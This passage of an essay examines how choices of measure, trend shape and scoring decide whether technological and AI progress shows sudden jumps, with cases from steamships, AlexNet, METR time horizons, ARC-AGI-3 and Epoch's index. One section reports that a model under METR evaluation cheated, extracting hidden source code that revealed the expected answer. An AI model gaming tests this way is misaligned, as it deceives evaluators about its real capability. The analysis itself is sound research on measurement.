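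A rough calculation is enough for the *Great Eastern*, which had 6.1 times the tonnage of the largest warship of 1852. For a random walk to produce a gain that large within six years even 5 percent of the time, the yearly noise would have to be about 0.44 on a logarithmic scale. In Farmer and Lafond's data, aluminium had noise of 0.08, which was high for a technology that improved so slowly.

A model built for records might suit other cases better. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) found that improvements in world records for finishing a video game in the shortest time follow a power law. They used this pattern to forecast later records more accurately than a forecast of no improvement. A model of this kind could generate artificial records directly. But a game has a shortest possible time, which players approach ever more slowly, while ships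 were growing faster and faster.

Any model of the artificial ships assumes a particular shape for smooth progress. If they grow exponentially, the *Great Eastern* will stand out by hundreds of years. If they grow hyperbolically, the specifications with exponential trends will find jumps even in histories simulated to be smooth. Hyperbolic growth could also explain the eleven substantial jumps that AI Impacts finds in the Royal Navy's tonnage record using its usual trends. A fair study would run the test under each assumption and report both results. For the Navy's ships, the results might well show that growth was too abrupt to be exponential but not too abrupt to be hyperbolic.

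### When the analyses answer different questions

The joint test can work with several overlapping measures. In the supplement to Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson's *Specification curve analysis* (2020), a simulation used five imperfect measures of one quantity that had no effect on the outcome. A badly chosen regression gave a false positive more than 40 percent of the time on each measure. Testing all five together against resampled data kept the rate close to 5 percent. However, the five measured the same quantity, while measures of a technology often capture different things.

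Del Giudice and Gangestad argued in 2021 that multiverse analysis can bias the result by pooling analyses that are not equivalent, according to *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman. Two analyses may not be equivalent because one uses a worse measurement, one is less precise, or they estimate different effects.

Analyses of the history of technology can differ in quality. The old tonnage formula uses only length and width, so it can misjudge a long, narrow steamship whose weight is known accurately. A trend drawn from 13 years of warship data is less precise than one drawn from 151 years. A researcher can deal with these differences by leaving out the poorer analysis or giving it less weight.

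Energy per kilogram and energy per dollar differ in a way that better data could not repair. The atomic bomb improved the first about 2,400-fold, while a unit of its energy cost about 1.6 times as much as from TNT, excluding development. The usual average for ratios is the geometric mean:

√(2,400 ÷ 1.6) ≈ 39

So the bomb was 39 times better on average, but that figure is useless both to a pilot who has to carry the bomb and to an official who has to pay for it. The average also depends on which measures are included. With three measures of weight that all improved 2,400-fold and one measure of cost, the same bomb would be about 300 times better on average.

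Disputes in social science show how much this can matter. Rohrer and colleagues describe a set of multiverse analyses by Ganslmeier and Vlandas whose results varied widely. Auspurg reanalysed them in 2025 and argued that many of the models were unjustified once the question was clear, and that those models caused much of the variation. On this account, the original analyses mixed uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the question. A curve that combined energy per kilogram with energy per dollar would also mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

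### Separate curves, side by side

The best reply to the objection is to keep the measures separate and vary the analytic choices within each one. Del Giudice and Gangestad similarly recommend separate multiverses when a researcher wants to explore different sets of control variables. For explosives, one curve would show that energy per kilogram jumped by thousands of years of progress on every trend AI Impacts tried. A second would show the price of energy under different assumptions about development costs, casings and delivery. A reader who cares about cost could then ignore the first curve, which would be impossible if the results were averaged together.

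Even when the measures are separated, two analyses of the same measure can test different things. Comparing the *Great Eastern* with an exponential trend tests whether the ship departed from steady percentage growth, while comparing it with a hyperbola tests whether it departed from growth whose percentage rate was already rising. Nobody knows which kind of growth naval architects should have expected in 1858. Del Giudice and Gangestad have a category for decisions like this, where the researcher cannot tell whether the options are equivalent, and Rohrer and colleagues expect such decisions to be common.

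Here too it is better to show the groups separately. The twelve results for tonnage have a median of about 247 years, but they range from 117 to 390 years against exponential growth and from 11 to 16 against hyperbolic growth. The median hides this disagreement between the trend shapes. Showing the groups separately gives the reader more numbers to digest, and having many separate curves brings back the problem of multiple comparisons, so analysts still have to fix the list of measures in advance and report it in full.

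### Who decides what is reasonable?

Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts have to choose the specifications and that different experts will choose differently. They think removing this judgement is neither possible nor desirable. Their method is meant to separate serious disagreements about theory from arbitrary differences in what people happened to report. After the hurricane study appeared, the same journal published four letters, each proposing an analysis in which the effect vanished. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that the journal could have published nearly 1,700 such letters, along with 37 defending the study.

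Disputes can continue even when both sides publish specification curves. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski ran them on three datasets and concluded that any link between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their decisions, ran a specification curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial link when they narrowed the measure to social media use and the group to girls.

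The *Great Eastern* shows how much a simple count depends on which specifications are included. Eight of the twelve, or 67 percent, give a jump of at least a hundred years. One could reasonably remove the straight lines because the Navy's tonnage curves upwards, and the share would fall to 50 percent. Keeping the straight lines but removing the hyperbola, because it predicts infinite ships, would raise the share to 100 percent.

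Rohrer and colleagues cite a warning by Hall and others about an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result as the most likely to be true. The 67 percent means that a researcher who picked one of the twelve specifications at random would report a large jump two times in three, not that the ship had a 67 percent probability of being a large jump. Hall and others prefer to treat every result as possible, however rare it is. This avoids judging results by how often they occur, but a poor specification can then widen the range of results as much as a good one, so the quality of the specifications matters even more.

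Researchers can make it harder to tailor the list of analyses to a desired result. Steegen and colleagues took their options from the original team's earlier papers where they could. A critic of AI Impacts could likewise use only trend rules that the group has applied somewhere in its own study. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes asking many people to suggest analyses, since one team can still add or omit some selectively. For ships, a naval historian and a statistician would probably suggest different analyses. Simonsohn and colleagues also note that researchers can preregister a whole curve, which is better than preregistering one arbitrary analysis from it.

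### Packing the curve with near-duplicates

A researcher can also shift a curve when every analysis in it is reasonable. Suppose a new machine jumps on one measure in all 12 specifications and improves smoothly on another in all 12, so that half of the results are jumps. The researcher then adds three measures closely related to the first, with 12 specifications each. If these all show jumps too, the share of jumps rises to 48 of 60 results, or 80 percent, without any change in the machine.

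AI Impacts tried to prevent this by leaving out near copies, such as energy per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb. Simonsohn and colleagues' rule against redundant specifications has the same purpose. But under both rules, someone has to decide how similar is too similar. Tonnage and displacement produced almost the same result for the *Great Eastern*, but AI Impacts had a good reason to look at both. It wanted to check that the old tonnage formula had not created the Navy's largest jump.

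The joint test gives some protection if the artificial histories reproduce the overlap between the measures. Near-duplicates then inflate the artificial curves as well as the real one, just as the similar regressions did for the shuffled hurricanes. But without long records of every measure, the researcher has to guess how closely the measures move together. A simpler safeguard is to give each group of related measures equal weight in any total. In the example, the four measures that jump would count as one group and the smooth measure as another, and the share of jumps would return to half.

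## Do claimed jumps in AI survive a change of measure?

AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, is one of the best-known breakthroughs in AI. It won the annual ImageNet competition in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4 percent, and no team in the two earlier contests had got below 25 percent. But AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds no ten-year jump on any of three measures.

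The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, a drop of 2.4 points. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points in 2012. That equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate, or a jump of about 3 years after subtracting the year that passed. AI Impacts doubts that errors fall in a straight line, because going from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than going from 2 to 1 percent, so it also tried the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate.

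| Measure | AlexNet's jump | Jump if the 2010 winner had scored 27.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 years | 7 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 years | 9 years |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 6 years | 12 years |

The last column shows how little evidence there is. The past trend is a single step between two contests, and if the 2010 winner had done slightly better, AlexNet would count as a substantial jump when measured by the reciprocal.

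### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models. On some tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these sudden gains came from how the tasks were scored.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all ten are right, while per-token scoring gives partial credit. Suppose also that each model is ten times the size of the last, and that each step in size halves the loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. If every token is equally hard and the errors are independent:

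Chance that one token is right = e^(−loss)

Chance that all ten are right = e^(−10 × loss)

| Model | Loss | One token right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| B | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| C | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| D | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| E | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| F | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, A and B would probably score zero, and the ability would seem to appear between C and E. When the formula for measuring a jump uses steps in size instead of years, it puts D about 12 steps ahead of a straight line through the exact-match scores of A and C. D is exactly on trend on the logarithm of the loss, but behind trend on the logarithm of the exact-match score, because that score rose about 400-fold per step from A to C and only 7-fold from C to D.

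Exact match may be closer than per-token scoring to what people want, since someone who needs a ten-digit account number has no use for nine correct digits. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that looks sudden on a yes-or-no measure and gradual on a finer one should still count as emergent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the answer depends on what a score means for mastery of the task as well as on the mathematical form of the measure.

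*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) looks for sudden changes in models at intermediate stages of training, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. It compares accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability a model gives to the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. With four choices, the Brier score is 0.75 for a model that gives each choice equal probability and 0 for a perfect model. All three measures start to improve only when the loss falls below a certain level.

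This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every case. But the horizontal axis is loss, not time. If loss falls steadily from year to year, a graph against time would show a flat line that bends upwards, which isn't necessarily a jump. The formula also can't measure the size of a jump from the flat part, because the past rate there is zero.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that occur at the same moment on several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Such simultaneous changes are harder to attribute to one scoring rule, although measures of the same text are likely to move together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

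### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

METR's time horizon depends on a scoring rule too. The group gives a model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

A model has a 50 percent chance of completing a task whose length equals its horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

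| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Globaia, a website that charts METR's data, gives a doubling time of 129 days for the trend since 2023. At that rate, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 19 months of progress, so the way cheating is scored could alone determine whether Sol seems ordinary or far ahead. That is still far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Ten years at the same rate would multiply the horizon more than 300 million times, which is why disputes about current models are mostly over months of progress.

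METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based partly on other test scores and partly on the long-term trend. This is a sensible way to assess one doubtful measurement but would be a poor way to look for jumps, because researchers who judge results by the trend will tend to doubt any that depart from it.

Less visible modelling choices also matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) varies these choices for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon in March 2026.

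| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The highest and lowest figures differ by about five months of progress. Leaving out the public tasks has such a large effect mainly because of four research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. The adjustment for task lengths is very uncertain, but it addresses a real problem. METR estimates that only about 80 percent of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

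A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent later. *How to game the METR plot* describes a related oddity in an analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded at roughly 60 percent of tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours.

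Most of the alternatives METR tried give time horizons within the wide confidence intervals of its estimates. However, they mostly lower the horizons of recent models and affect older ones less, so they would make recent progress look slower. One of the measure's main authors warned in a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons that many people overstate its precision.

Changing the set of tasks also changes the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, but Naam's explanation, that tests a computer can mark leave out much of the mess of real work, is plausible. *AI R&D-relevant model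 capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. To play, a language model needs a harness, the software that connects it to the game and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

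The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, so the harness mattered more than the effort.

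News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that The Next Web's own launch coverage had left this out. Comparing these scores from different harnesses shows a gain of 92 points. With the Standard harness for both, the gain is 55 points, which is still large.

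Whether the scores show a jump depends on the scale. The table adds GPT-5.5's score from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and converts every score into odds, treating each score as a simple success rate.

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Gain in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7 | 20-fold |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22 | 5-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 33 | 4-fold |

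Astra made the largest of the three steps in percentage points but the smallest in odds. ARC Prize's scores also reflect how many actions a player uses, so converting them to odds only rescales them. But percentage points are no more natural a measure when scores start near zero and cannot pass 100.

The harness also affects which model appears to have made the jump. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the Strands harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. If the result holds up under ARC Prize's conditions, an earlier model could already nearly complete the test, and Astra's near-perfect score would not show a jump in the models themselves.

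### When did AI progress speed up?

A trend can also become steeper without any single model standing far above it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty tests into one score for each model. The research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It links this change to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also notes a similar acceleration of 40 percent in METR's horizons in October 2024.

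The April date does not fit that explanation well because it is five months too early. Elsewhere, Epoch AI starts the faster trend in September 2024, with OpenAI's first reasoning models, and compares 14 points a year since then with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. The acceleration is about 1.9 times when the frontier's trend is split at the April date, and about 2.3 times in the September version, which groups models by type.

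The starting date matters even more for individual models. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model of December 2024, scored 142.3, compared with 127.3 for the best model in April. Using Epoch's published scores and AI Impacts' method of drawing a line from the first point to the last, its lead over the trend up to April would be:

| First model in the trend | Past progress per year | o1's lead |
|---|---|---|
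| GLaM, December 2021 | 7.9 points | 1.2 years |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.2 points | 2.9 years |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.4 points | 10.4 years |

o1 could count as a substantial jump, but only if the trend starts with GPT-4. That trend would probably fail a robustness check, because the confidence interval for GPT-4's score runs from 114.6 to 132.7, far wider than the 1.5 points gained over the following year. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are also highly uncertain, but including them makes earlier progress look faster and so makes the acceleration smaller.

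Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a much more thorough check. It covers four measures: the index, METR's horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers prepared the data in four ways and fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. One curve could bend once, at a date software chose from the data, with a penalty for the extra complexity.

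Searching the data for the date of a break makes it easier to find a false one, as economists learned from American output. Epoch AI guarded against this by fitting each curve to early data and testing its predictions on later models. They decided in advance that their main test would be predictions up to six months ahead. They also checked whether removing a single model or a block of data would change which curve did best.

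Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit for these gave reasoning models a separate line, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration and was best fitted by a single straight line. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

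The result therefore holds for many choices of curve and data, but not for every measure. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have focused their training. They also overlap, so they confirm the result less strongly than three unrelated measures would. Epoch AI adds that the division between reasoning models and others is imperfect, because companies changed several things about their models within a few months.

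### Claude Mythos Preview and the speed of Anthropic

Two May 2026 assessments of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The model exceeded the UK AI Security Institute's trends for cyber tasks, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "not actually far off trend" on Epoch's index. A broad index gives little weight to an unusually large gain in one field, and Epoch's index had already started rising faster when Mythos Preview appeared.

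Debate soon turned to whether Mythos Preview was a single step or part of a faster trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Globaia, the rate rose from about 15 points a year to 29. If one model had produced all of the extra 14 points in a year, its jump would equal just under a year of progress at the earlier rate.

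The answer also depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change in speed, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with different subsets of models and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. Globaia reports that the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR added other companies' models. METR thinks the lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, but too low if those competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests.

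Grouping models by company can change the apparent cause of a jump. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration may be a late effect of the training methods behind OpenAI's, instead of a sign that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, by contrast, attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with considerable uncertainty.

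Outsiders cannot fully test these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the redacted details could help other companies go faster.

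By November 2026, the best score on Epoch's index had reached 174, according to Globaia. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is fixed at 150 on the scale, so the gain is 24 points in about 15 months. The newest model is therefore about five months ahead of the trend of 14 points a year.

### Which measures came before the models?

Several of these measures existed before the models they were used to assess. ImageNet had used error rates since 2010, METR already counted cheating as failure before it tested Sol, and Epoch's index predates Mythos Preview. Nobody could have invented them to suit the models, but people could still disagree about the shape of the trend, the meaning of a failure or the importance of cyber tasks.

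METR and Epoch AI designed their measures after the 2024 acceleration that they found with them. METR introduced its time horizon in March 2025, and Epoch AI published the method behind its index the same year. They may not have chosen these measures because they showed an acceleration, and later tests on unseen data lessen that concern. But Epoch AI's index keeps changing, because Epoch AI refits it as new models and tests arrive. GPT-4 had a score of 125.8 in the data that ran to December 2025, and Globaia gives it 122 in November 2026. If the other scores had stayed the same, that revision would cut o1's ten-year lead to about two and a half years.

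ARC-AGI-3's harnesses are an intermediate case. The Standard harness came before Astra. OpenAI argued for preserving a model's reasoning in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, after Sol's low scores and about five weeks before Astra's results. The change was therefore post hoc for Sol but not for Astra, although a company that proposes a change to a test may already know how its next model performs.

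Before it launched the test, ARC Prize also predicted that AI would need more actions than people even when it solved a game. That prediction clearly failed, since Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. But that figure comes from the Provider Adapter, so even this result depends partly on a choice made after the prediction.
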